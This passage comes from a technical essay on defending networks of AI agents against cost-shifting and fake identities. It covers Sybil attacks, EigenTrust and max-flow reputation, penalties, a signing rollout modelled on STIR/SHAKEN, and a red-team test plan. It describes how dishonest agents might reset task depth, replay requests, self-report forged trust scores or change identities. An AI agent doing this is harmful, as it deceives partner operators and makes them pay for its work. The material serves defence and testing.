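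The closest draft standard is Birkholz and Heldt's format for agent conversations. Attestation would make the format's token counts more trustworthy only if the recording software ran in the attested environment. None of these systems appears to attest the number of hops or requests.

A2A has no message field for attestation evidence either. Two operators could agree on an extension, or put the evidence in the certificate that a peer presents when it connects, which Birkholz and colleagues give as an option.

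### Is it worth it for a small operator?

Checking evidence takes little time. Judging from Sakurai's figures, an ordinary TDX check takes about 14 milliseconds and an SGX check through Microsoft's remote service takes about 120. The larger burden is the staff time needed to review the gateway's code, maintain the list of hashes, register keys and follow news of hardware attacks.

Attestation adds little if the operator already has spending caps. With five peers capped at $20 a day each, the operator can lose at most $100 a day whether or not the peers attest their gateways. Attestation is more useful as a condition for a higher cap. If the operator allows $50 a day to a peer with an attested gateway, forged evidence from that peer can cost the operator at most $30 a day more than before.

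For careless but honest peers, stating the software version in each message would be simpler than attestation. A self-interested peer would probably find forgery too much trouble if the savings were small. But in the earlier cost example, one reset can push $6.00 of work onto other operators. If the peer saved that whole amount each time, $1,000 of equipment would pay for itself after 167 resets.

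Small operators could instead have an outside service keep the counter, like the separate trusted service that Chun and colleagues considered. Each call would need a fresh number signed by the service, and no member would need special hardware. The service would add a short network delay to every call, and if it went offline, all calls would stop, as they would with a shared list of spent tokens.

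## Identity, reputation and penalties

Most of these defences depend on each peer having one identity and keeping it. If identities are free, a party limited to 60 requests a minute can open 100 of them and send 6,000, which costs the receiver $300 a minute at 5 cents a task. A bad reputation doesn't hurt such a party either, because when a partner catches one identity cheating, the party switches to another, and its other identities can vouch for the new one.

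### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that it is hard to stop one party from posing as several unless an authority certifies identities. A receiver that knows strangers only through their messages can't tell whether two identities belong to the same party. Its only test is to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. In Douceur's example, the receiver sends each identity a random number, and the identity has to find data that makes the hash of the two together end in a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the receiver can check an answer with a single hash.

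Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest peer can pass as 50 identities.
- If the receiver tests newcomers at different times, one computer can pass any number of tests, one after another.
- If the receiver accepts anyone for whom, say, 5 accepted identities vouch, a group that controls 5 can bring in unlimited fakes.
- If 100 honest receivers run their tests at different times and 5 vouchers are enough, even the weakest party can get 20 identities accepted.

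The tests would therefore work only if all parties had nearly equal resources and tested each other at the same time. Neither condition is realistic for agents, which run on anything from a laptop to a data centre.

The remaining option is to rely on an authority, which can be implicit. A system that identifies peers by IP address relies on the organisations that assign the addresses, and Douceur warned that a change in how they assign them can weaken the system without anyone noticing. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, explicit certification requires a manual or in-person check in practice to make sure that each party gets only one certificate, and the authority also has to discover and revoke stolen identities.

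An agent operator only needs a second identity to cost a peer more than the peer can gain from it, so it doesn't have to ensure that every party has exactly one identity.

### What an identity binds a peer to

| Identity | What a successful check shows | What a second identity takes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The holder of a key published this card, and nobody has changed it | A new key and an address for the card |
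| Signed web request | The holder of a key sent this request | A new key and, under Web Bot Auth, an address to publish it |
| Self-issued agent identity | The same party is using the same key as before | A new key |
| Agent identity from a company's login system | That company registered the agent | A new entry in the company's own system |
| Operator account with the receiver | The receiver has checked this organisation | Another organisation that passes the check |

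To sign an A2A agent card, software first rewrites it in a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the signer and the client process identical text. It signs this text and adds to the card the signature, the name of the key and usually a web address for the public key. The signature protects against what Ghumare calls shadowing, where a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where calls are sent. A client should also check that the key belongs to the expected domain, because otherwise a forger could sign the altered card with its own key and list its own web address for that key.

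A card describes an agent that accepts calls. It doesn't show who is making a call, since anyone can download a public card and send it. To identify itself, the caller can sign the request. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request, such as the address, the time and a hash of the content. Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort, applies this to bots that visit websites. The bot's operator publishes its public keys on its domain, and each request includes their location.

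This ties a request to a domain, which costs perhaps $10 a year. Subdomains are free, so an operator that counts requests separately for a1.example.com and a2.example.com gives its peers as many allowances as they like. It should count by registered domain, with exceptions for hosting companies whose customers share a domain.

AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, issues credentials called Agent Badges. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an operator can derive an agent's identity from a login system such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, or issue the identity itself. Verifying a badge shows where it came from, but the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. A company can create thousands of valid entries in its own login system, and creating a self-issued identity takes as little effort as generating a key.

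Only the operator account depends on a check that the receiver controls, so it is the best place to apply the operator cap described earlier.

### How EigenTrust calculates reputation

A receiver with no experience of a peer can ask others. One well-known way to combine their opinions is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file sharing. Each peer i gives each other peer j a score s(i,j), the number of good dealings minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust turns negative scores into 0 and divides the rest by their total:

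c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i,k), 0)

Every peer's opinions therefore add up to 1, and nobody gets more influence by handing out huge scores. The trust in peer j is then the sum of what others think of it, weighted by how much the network trusts them:

new t(j) = (1 − a) · Σᵢ c(i,j) · t(i) + a · p(j)

Here p gives extra weight to peers that the designers trusted from the start, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The calculation starts with t equal to p and repeats until the values settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than 10 rounds.

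Suppose the planner, the flight specialist and the visa agent rate one another as follows, with the values of c in brackets:

| Rater | Planner | Flight specialist | Visa agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 6 (0.75) | 2 (0.25) |
| Flight specialist | 5 (0.5) | – | 5 (0.5) |
| Visa agent | 4 (1) | 0 (0) | – |

The planner is the only pre-trusted agent, and a is 0.2. After one round, the flight specialist has 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.6, the visa agent has 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2, and the planner has 0.2. The values then settle at those in the second column below.

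Now the flight specialist creates one fake agent. It stops rating anyone else, and the two give each other all their trust.

| Agent | Trust if all are honest | Trust with one fake agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.490 | 0.238 |
| Flight specialist | 0.294 | 0.397 |
| Visa agent | 0.216 | 0.048 |
| Fake agent | – | 0.317 |

The fake agent ends up with more trust than the planner, even though it has never done any work. Because the planner is pre-trusted, a fifth of the trust returns to it in every round. This limits the damage, but the rest of the trust circulates between the two colluders.

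Kamvar and colleagues found in simulations that EigenTrust greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of peers colluded. The difference is probably that a peer that mostly supplies bad files earns little trust from honest peers. The flight specialist earns the planner's trust by doing good work and uses it to promote its fake. An agent that books flights well but lies about depth would be in the same position.

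### Which reputation formulas resist fake identities

According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybil identities, but some asymmetric ones are. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the names of two agents only swaps their scores.

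Symmetric functions are vulnerable to copying. The flight specialist could create a fake planner, a fake flight specialist and a fake visa agent that rate one another as the real ones do, and a symmetric function must then give the fake planner the same score as the real one. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), lists a stronger theorem under which one extra identity is enough to defeat any symmetric function.

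An asymmetric function starts from a particular agent, such as the one that wants to know whom to trust. This is not enough by itself, since the EigenTrust example also started from the planner. Limiting how much trust can pass through each relationship helps. The max-flow method does this by treating trust like water in pipes. Each pipe is as wide as one agent's trust in another, and an agent's score is the most that can flow to it from the asking agent.

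Suppose the planner trusts the flight specialist up to $30, based on past work. If the flight specialist vouches for a fake agent up to $1,000, the planner still trusts the fake only up to $30, because its trust in the flight specialist limits how much that specialist can vouch for.

One remaining weakness is that an agent can improve its rank by lowering another agent's score. If the flight specialist also vouches for the honest visa agent up to $50, the visa agent scores $40, with $10 coming directly and $30 through the flight specialist. The flight specialist can withdraw its support to cut that score to $10 and move ahead with its own $30. This fits Loiseau's statement that fake identities can't raise an agent's score under max-flow but that an agent can still improve its rank. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow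 as safe for both score and rank, which seems right only if the attacker can't lower anyone else's score. Loiseau names PathRank as a method that protects rank too.

The other weakness is more serious for interaction limits. Stannat and colleagues point out that many fakes can each have a modest score and still gain a lot together. If the flight specialist controls 100 fakes with scores of $30 each, a planner that gives each agent credit equal to its score would risk $3,000 based on $30 of trust. The planner should instead charge everything an introduced agent uses to the peer that introduced it, so that all 100 fakes share the same $30.

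*Anduin* (2026) applies max-flow to marketplaces where agents buy services from one another. A buyer's trust flows to the providers it has already paid, from them to their other buyers, and from those buyers to a new provider. The new provider's score can't exceed what the first buyer has already settled with its known providers, and nobody else can change that amount. But several new providers may reach this maximum, and the buyer then can't rank them.

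### Where a trust score comes from

A2A has no standard place for these scores. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) notes that A2A agent cards have no field for reliability or trust, so a good agent and one that exaggerates can publish the same card.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, puts such information in three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description. The reputation registry holds clients' feedback on agents. The validation registry records the results of checks by third parties, such as repeating a piece of work or examining attestation evidence. Nobody can secretly edit an entry, but an agent's owner can open more blockchain accounts and post praise from them for little more than transaction fees. The number of registered agents or good reviews is therefore weak evidence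 of real use. A reader can limit a summary to reviewers it chooses, which makes the score asymmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense, but the reader then needs its own grounds for choosing them.

The Microsoft toolkit described earlier has a more direct problem, at least in its tutorial. In Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention*, the receiving operator refuses callers with a trust score below 300 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The score is part of the caller's own message:

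```json
"x-agentmesh-trust": {
  "source_did": "did:mesh:agent-new",
  "source_trust_score": 100
}
```

The tutorial's tests pass if the software refuses this caller and accepts another with a score of 500. The tests contain no signature, and nothing in the tutorial registers either caller or records its score beforehand. This is consistent with the software accepting whatever score a caller reports, which would let a dishonest caller claim 1,000. The software may still check the score against another record, since the tutorial doesn't show how it evaluates the score internally.

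An operator can test whether the software trusts the score in a caller's message by sending a request from an invented identity with a score of 1,000. If the software accepts that score, the operator should replace it with one from its own records before the check runs. The operator should test the identifier in the same way. The tutorial allows each source agent 30 requests a minute, but a caller could avoid that limit by using a new name for every request if the software also takes the source's name from the message. The tutorial's list of blocked skills is safer because the software refuses those skills even to a caller with a score of 1,000.

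EigenTrust (Kamvar et al.) prevents peers from calculating or storing their own trust values. It assigns each peer's value to several other peers, chosen by a hash of that peer's ID, and settles disagreements between them by majority vote.

### False accusations and shared blame

Reputation also gives competitors a way to harm each other. If a single complaint lowers an agent's limit, a rival airline's agent can complain about the flight specialist every day. EigenTrust reduces this risk by treating a negative score as 0, so an accuser can withdraw its own support but can't cancel anyone else's. The drawback is that a known cheat gets the same score as a stranger.

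An operator can instead treat complaints according to their evidence:

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Two conflicting statements signed by the same agent | Penalise that agent |
| Receipts signed by both sides that contradict a report | Penalise the agent that signed the report |
| A complaint without signatures | Record it, and perhaps check the agent more often |
| A dispute that could be either neighbour's fault | Let the two stop dealing with each other |

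The last case arises in the protocol by Laws and colleagues when one agent rejects another's message. Repeated disputes can help identify which agent is at fault. If the visa agent has disputes with 12 partners and none of them has any other disputes, the visa agent is the likely cause. The investigator should compare disputes per call, because an agent with 10,000 calls will have more disputes than one with 100.

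Fake identities can reverse this conclusion. One party could create 12 agents and have each start a dispute with the honest visa agent, so that the honest agent looks like the common cause. The investigator should therefore count disputes by operator and give little weight to identities that cost nothing. Penalizing both suspects equally would also be dangerous, because an attacker could sacrifice a new $1 identity to damage one that took its owner two years to build up.

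### When a penalty deters cheating

A peer that cares only about money will refrain from cheating if the expected loss is larger than the gain:

chance of detection × loss > gain

The loss has an upper limit. If a penalty costs more than starting again under a new name, the peer will start again. So without some hold on the operator itself, the loss can't exceed the cost of a new identity, and the condition becomes:

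cost of a new identity > gain / chance of detection

In the earlier cost example, one reset pushes $6.00 of work onto others. If the peer saves that whole amount each time and partners detect 30% of resets, it will reset 3⅓ times on average before someone catches it, saving $6.00 / 0.3 = $20. A new identity therefore has to cost more than $20.

| Chance of detection | Minimum cost of a new identity |
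|---|---|
| 10% | $60.00 |
| 30% | $20.00 |
| 60% | $10.00 |
| 90% | $6.67 |

This assumes that partners react before the peer can cheat again. If they compare records only at night and the peer makes 400 resets during the day, it saves $2,400 before they can react. Even if detection were certain, it wouldn't deter the peer unless a new identity cost more than $2,400. A spending cap at the boundary helps by limiting what the peer can gain before partners compare records.

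Detection also has to be accurate. If a check wrongly penalizes an honest peer once in 200 tasks, a $20 loss adds an expected 10 cents to every task, which is twice what the task costs to run. The condition also doesn't apply to an attacker that is willing to pay to cause damage.

Mittal uses a similar condition for agents that exaggerate their skills: honesty is the better choice for an agent once the burden of keeping up a false claim outweighs the gain from it. That burden can include tests the agent is likely to fail and business it loses when clients find out. The argument also relies on agents keeping the same identity long enough to build a history.

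### What honest newcomers pay

A receiver can't distinguish a new peer from an old cheat with a new name, so a penalty for cheats also falls on newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the resulting loss in a model where players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see every name's record, but anyone can take a new name for free.

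If everyone trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again. One stable solution is for newcomers to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. A player who changes names is treated as a newcomer again, which cancels the gain from cheating. When a tenth of the players leave in each round and newcomers replace them, a player stays for 10 rounds on average and could earn 10 points under full cooperation. This treatment of newcomers lowers each player's earnings by about half a point, or 5%.

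Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than always punishing newcomers in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. A group could wait to punish newcomers until someone has cheated, but in a large group someone nearly always has, if only by accident.

The share lost to dues rises when players stay for less time, and is 14% when they stay for an average of 4 rounds. Some operators start a new agent for every task. If each agent had to earn trust separately, most would finish before they had any. Operators should therefore pay the dues once for all their agents.

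Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee. The fee itself wastes nothing, since the money goes to someone else, but players differ in wealth. In their example, a unit of money is worth 1 point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. Cheating once gains a player 1 point, so the fee has to be at least 100 units to deter a rich player. For a poor player, that fee is worth 100 points, far more than the 10 it can hope to earn. Similarly, a fee on AI agents that deters a large company from cheating could keep out a student with one useful agent.

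Their preferred solution was an intermediary that gives each person a single identifier for each community. With blind signatures, as in Privacy Pass, the intermediary needn't know which identifier belongs to whom. But it must recognise anyone who asks for a second identifier in the same community. This is harder when the applicants are companies, because one owner can register several.

### Six ways to raise the cost of cheating

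| Method | What a cheat loses | Main burden on honest peers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting limit | Income while it rebuilds trust | Slow start | A cheat can prepare identities in advance |
| Deposit | The deposit | Money tied up | Someone has to judge each case |
| Payment per call | The price of every call | Billing and fees | A paying attacker can still cause load |
| Proof of work | Computing time | The same computing time | Rich parties barely notice |
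| Contract | Damages and future business | Negotiation | Small claims aren't worth a lawsuit |
| Exclusion | The value of its identity | Risk of a wrongful ban | Has no effect if identities are free |

**Low starting limits.** An operator might allow a new peer $1 of work a day and raise this to $20 after three weeks. If full access is worth $1 a day more to the peer than limited access, starting again costs it $21 over the three weeks, just above the $20 in the example. But a cheat could open 10 identities today and use them one by one after they mature. The operator can base increases on completed, paid work instead of age. It also needs a combined cap for all new peers, such as $20 a day, because 100 new identities at $1 each could otherwise get $100 of work a day. However, fake identities can use up this cap at honest newcomers' expense. Friedman and Resnick found slow starts less efficient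 than dues paid to someone else, because nobody benefits from the work that newcomers aren't allowed to request.

**Deposits.** A $25 deposit would be enough in the example, and an honest peer gets it back. A peer with 20 partners would need $500 if each held its own deposit, so a group may prefer a common one. Unlike a simple fee, a deposit requires someone to decide when a peer forfeits it, which Friedman and Resnick saw as its disadvantage. Mittal suggests that those who certify agents should also post bonds, which would go to the clients they harm. That compensates victims but also rewards false accusations, so forfeiture should require signed evidence.

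**Payment per call** removes most of the gain from cheating, so it doesn't depend on detection. Suppose every agent charges for its own work and for everything it delegates. An agent that resets the count and creates 3 tasks then pays for three trees of 40 tasks each, at $2.00 a tree, which is the same $6.00 it was trying to push onto others. Fake identities don't help, because an operator using 100 of them pays for 100 times as many calls. A2A doesn't handle payment, but Ghumare mentions that Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a separate layer for it. The receiver should collect the money before it runs the task, or the peer could change its identity and leave the bill unpaid. Payment doesn't stop loops, but it makes the operator of the faulty agent pay for them.

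An operator could require proof of work, such as a puzzle like Douceur's, for each new identity. If an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, a puzzle that costs $20 to solve takes 400 hours. An honest newcomer with one processor would need more than two weeks, while a party with 1,000 idle processors would need 24 minutes. The computation produces nothing useful, so a $20 fee is nearly always better where peers have a way to pay.

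**Contracts.** A contract can make the penalty larger than the cost of a new identity, because it binds the company behind the agent, and a company can't change its name as easily as a key. It can also require the company to keep receipts, allow audits and pay for work that its agents cause by resetting counts. A single $6.00 reset won't justify legal action, but a clause can let the receiver deduct proven losses from the next invoice without going to court. Contracts suit a few regular partners better than the thousands of strangers that agents can call through A2A.

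**Exclusion.** A banned peer loses whatever its identity is worth, which may be three weeks of waiting, a $25 deposit or a valuable contract. Bans work best when partners share the evidence, because losing one customer out of 20 may not deter a peer. Each partner should check the signatures on the evidence itself before acting, because a shared blacklist that anyone can add to would be the easiest way to get a competitor banned.

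## Introducing checked counts while many peers send none, and testing them

Signed hop records help only if peers send them, and at first most won't. If an operator gives unsigned messages the same service as signed ones, a dishonest peer leaves its records out, which is known as a downgrade attack. But refusing unsigned messages cuts off honest peers with older software, which may be nearly all of the operator's peers.

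US phone companies have had this problem for years. Congress gave them until 30 June 2021 to start signing caller IDs, and many calls still arrive unsigned.

### How phone companies sign calls

Scammers often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. To prevent this, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires US phone companies to use a framework called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's company signs the number and adds a letter indicating how much it knows about the caller. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

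The letters, called attestation levels, are the company's own claims and are unrelated to remote attestation of hardware. The definitions below come from the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from May. The percentages come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software.

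| Level | What the caller's company claims | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It can't claim A or B, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

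TransNexus reports that 54.8% of calls arrive signed, the highest share it has seen. It doesn't explain why the three levels add up to only 47.5%.

A call with a C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But many more calls have an A, so out of every 1,000 calls, about 5 are robocalls with an A and 6 are robocalls with a C. A company that blocked every C and trusted every A would let through nearly as many signed robocalls as it stopped.

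### Signatures that disappear on the way

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use the internet protocol, so a call loses its signature if it crosses older equipment anywhere on its path. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), an earlier set of proposals, notes that honest companies can then lose the benefit of what they spent on signing, and that other companies may block their calls or label them as spam. In comments quoted by the FCC, ACA International and other groups contend that scammers deliberately route calls over old equipment to remove the signatures.

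The share of phone calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38.0% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and its earlier figures. TransNexus partly blamed older equipment. Yet STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, reported that the number of companies allowed to sign grew by more than 550 in 2025, to over 1,900. An agent operator should therefore track the share of requests that arrive with valid records, because that share can fall even as more peers support signing.

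Averages can also hide large differences. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones.

### Signed calls with false claims

The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of those calls in August 2026. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used faked numbers and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

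The FCC names unclear rules and dishonest companies as the two main causes. Agent operators can expect the same mix of carelessness and self-interest.

Signatures help investigators because they identify the company responsible, even if its claim about the caller is false. According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, the originating company had signed 65% of the suspicious calls that the industry traced to their source that year.

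For agents, the counterpart of an A attestation is a signed claim that a task is a root task. Peers will probably make that claim whenever it benefits them, so an operator should base a peer's allowance on the signer's past conduct, as TransNexus advises phone companies to do.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, a final rule, also titled *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), has required phone companies to sign calls with their own certificates instead of a third party's. STI-GA links most of the year's growth in authorised companies to this change. In December, the FCC (2025) applied its robocall certification rules to internet phone companies that get numbers directly. In November 2026, it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting US numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

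Other changes began as proposals:

- **April 2025:** Companies with older networks would have two years to upgrade them or adopt another way to authenticate calls, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.
- **May 2026:** Companies would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over the internet protocol, except public safety calls and calls arriving from abroad. They also couldn't deliberately choose a route that drops signatures.
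- **July 2026:** The FCC (2026) would tighten the filing rules for its Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies must register.

The two parts of the May proposal depend on each other. The FCC asked whether blocking alone would lead dishonest companies to hand over all their calls through old equipment, where calls normally lack signatures. An agent operator would create the same loophole if it refused unsigned A2A messages but accepted the same tasks by email.

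### Where agents differ from phone companies

Phone companies are registered, and there are far fewer of them than agent operators. The FCC's database listed 10,872 in April 2026, and each company that signs calls pays at least $450 a year towards the system. An agent operator needs only a domain, which costs perhaps $10, and no regulator can make it update its software.

Even registration has limits. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 registrations that broke its rules. STI-GA found only 52 that might belong to companies allowed to sign, and seven of those companies had lost that right as a result by the end of 2025. Some companies had quickly registered again, and others may have had a second registration under an affiliate's name.

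Phone numbers also have known holders, so a company can check whether a customer may use one. Nobody assigns root tasks in this way.

Agents have one advantage over phone companies in tracing missing records. When a phone company receives an unsigned call, a company in the middle of the path may have lost the signature, and the receiving company can't easily tell which one. The visa agent receives its task directly from the flight specialist, so if the planner's record is missing, it can ask the flight specialist to send the record or explain why it can't.

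### Removing the reward for leaving records out

The visa company should set its agent's rules so that a peer never gets a larger allowance by dropping its records. When counts were unsigned, the company had to treat a missing count like a count of 1, because anyone could write 1. Signed records let it treat the two differently, because a peer that claims to have started a chain does so in its own name and can lose its allowance later.

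Four rules follow:

1. **Deep tasks.** If the visa agent refused signed tasks at depth 5 but accepted unsigned ones, a peer would gain by removing the records. It should accept both but make no outward calls for either.
2. **Shared caps.** Signed and unsigned tasks should count towards the same operator cap. Otherwise a peer could use up its signed allowance and then start on an unsigned one.
3. **Invalid signatures.** During the rollout, the visa agent should treat a faulty signature like a missing one and tell the peer what is wrong. If it treated faulty signatures more harshly, honest peers with new software would be safer not signing. A cancelled key is different, and the visa agent should refuse it.
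4. **Gaps.** If the planner doesn't sign, the flight specialist should be able to sign a statement that it received the task from the planner without a record. The visa agent then knows that the depth is at least 2. It should offer the same spending allowance as for a root task, so that the flight specialist has little reason to hide the gap.

The FCC asked for comments on a similar idea for phone calls. A company that accepts an unsigned call would add the name of the company that sent it and say whether the call came over older equipment.

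### A rollout in four stages

Suppose the visa company starts with the caps used earlier: $20 a day per agent, $50 per operator and $200 overall. It could introduce signatures as follows. The thresholds are examples that each operator should adjust to its own traffic.

| Stage | Daily allowance without signatures | Daily allowance with signatures | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log only | $20 per agent | $20 per agent | After four weeks, if fewer than 1 in 1,000 signatures from honest partners fail |
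| 2. Reward signing | $20 per agent | $40 per agent | When most unsigned operators spend under $5 a day, and after three months' notice |
| 3. Lower the unsigned allowance | $5 per operator, no outward calls | $40 per agent | When nearly all costly tasks arrive signed |
| 4. Require signatures for costly tasks | As in stage 3, but no task over 25 cents | $40 per agent | – |

In stage 1, the visa agent checks every record but refuses nothing based on the result. It also logs what the later stages would have refused. If the log shows 20 unsigned operators and 18 of them spend less than $5 a day, stage 3 will affect only two, and the visa company can contact both beforehand.

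The larger allowance in stage 2 gives busy peers a reason to sign. Peers that send two questions a day won't need it, and the visa company can let them go without signing, since each costs it 10 cents a day. Waiting for everyone to sign could take years. Even with a legal requirement, phone companies were signing just over half of calls after five years.

Stage 4 applies to work such as preparing a tour group's visa applications, which might cost $2. The visa company shouldn't mark the signing extension as required on its main agent card, because A2A would then require it to refuse even simple questions from older clients. It could instead offer the costly service through a second agent whose card requires the extension.

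If honest refusals rise after any change, the visa company should go back one stage until it has found the cause. After stage 4, its allowances would be:

| Class of peer | Daily allowance | Daily cap for the whole class | Outward calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operator, signed or not | $1 per operator | $20 | None |
| Checked operator, unsigned tasks | $5 per operator | $40 | None |
| Checked operator, signed tasks | $40 per agent, $50 per operator | $140 | Up to 3, none from depth 4 |

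A checked operator is one whose company details the visa company has verified. The three class caps add up to the overall $200 and stop a flood of new or unsigned peers from using up the money set aside for partners that sign.

### A test with a dishonest peer

Before each stage, the visa company should attack its own system. It needs a dishonest test peer with a checked account, an honest test peer that signs correctly, and dummy agents to receive the visa agent's outward calls so that the test doesn't cost real partners money. The company should run the test on a copy of its system and reset the budgets between attacks.

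The visa agent reserves 5 cents for its own work and 5 cents for each outward call, so a task with 3 outward calls uses 20 cents. With the final allowances, the results should be:

| What the test peer does | Expected response | Measure to watch | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omits:** sends 200 tasks without records | Runs 100, refuses 100 | Spending per peer ($5) | A 101st task runs, or a dummy gets a call |
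| **Resets:** passes on 300 tasks from depth 4 as new signed chains | Runs 200, refuses 100 | Depth found afterwards (5, not 1) | Spending exceeds $40, or a later comparison finds fewer than 60 of the 200 resets |
| **Replays:** sends one signed request 50 times | Runs it once, refuses 49 or returns the first answer | Spending per peer (20 cents) | It runs twice |
| **Splits:** turns one task into 500, sends them together and keeps retrying | Runs 10 at a time, stops after 200 in a day | Spending per peer ($40) and honest requests refused | An 11th task runs at the same time, spending exceeds $40, or the honest peer loses a request |
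| **Changes identity:** uses several agents, then 100 new domains with 20 tasks each | Stops the agents at $50 together and the domains at $20 together | Combined spending and honest requests refused | Either total is higher, or the honest peer loses a request |

The visa agent can't refuse the first 200 resets, because they look exactly like real root tasks. The test can only show whether the cap holds and whether the visa company can find the resets later by comparing its log with those of the agents that gave the test peer its tasks. Finding 60 of 200 is a detection rate of 30%, the rate behind the $20 identity cost in the earlier example. If the company finds fewer, it should ask for a larger deposit or offer a smaller allowance.

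The replays should go to different servers, because a server that keeps its own list of used call IDs won't recognize a copy of a call that another server received. Some replays should also arrive after a restart. The test peer should also sign with a revoked key, because checking the signature alone isn't enough. TransNexus reported that investigators who traced phone calls in 2025 found that a few companies had signed with revoked certificates.

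During each of the five attacks, the honest peer sends 200 simple questions, spread over the day. These cost $10, well within its allowance, so the visa agent should answer all of them. Even if the agent answers all 1,000 questions across the five attacks, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be about 0.3%, so the visa company should keep measuring it in real traffic. A second honest peer should act as a newcomer. Some of its requests will probably be refused once the 100 domains have used up the $20 for new operators, and the visa company has to decide whether it can accept that.

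### The greatest loss

Suppose the flight specialist's operator becomes dishonest after stage 4. If it signs its tasks, it can cost the visa company $50 a day through its own account and another $20 through new identities, for a total of $70. If it doesn't sign, it can cost the company at most $25 ($5 plus $20). Many dishonest operators together could use up the whole $200. These figures could double around midnight, when the caps reset.

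The visa company's partners could lose more. With $50, the flight specialist's operator can have the visa agent run 250 tasks at a claimed depth of 1. If every agent creates 3 more tasks for each one it receives, each of the 250 leads to 3 tasks at depth 2, 9 at depth 3 and 27 at depth 4. That makes 9,750 tasks for other operators, or $487.50 a day, unless their own caps stop the work sooner. The flight specialist's operator can't cause this with unsigned tasks, because the visa agent makes no outward calls for them.
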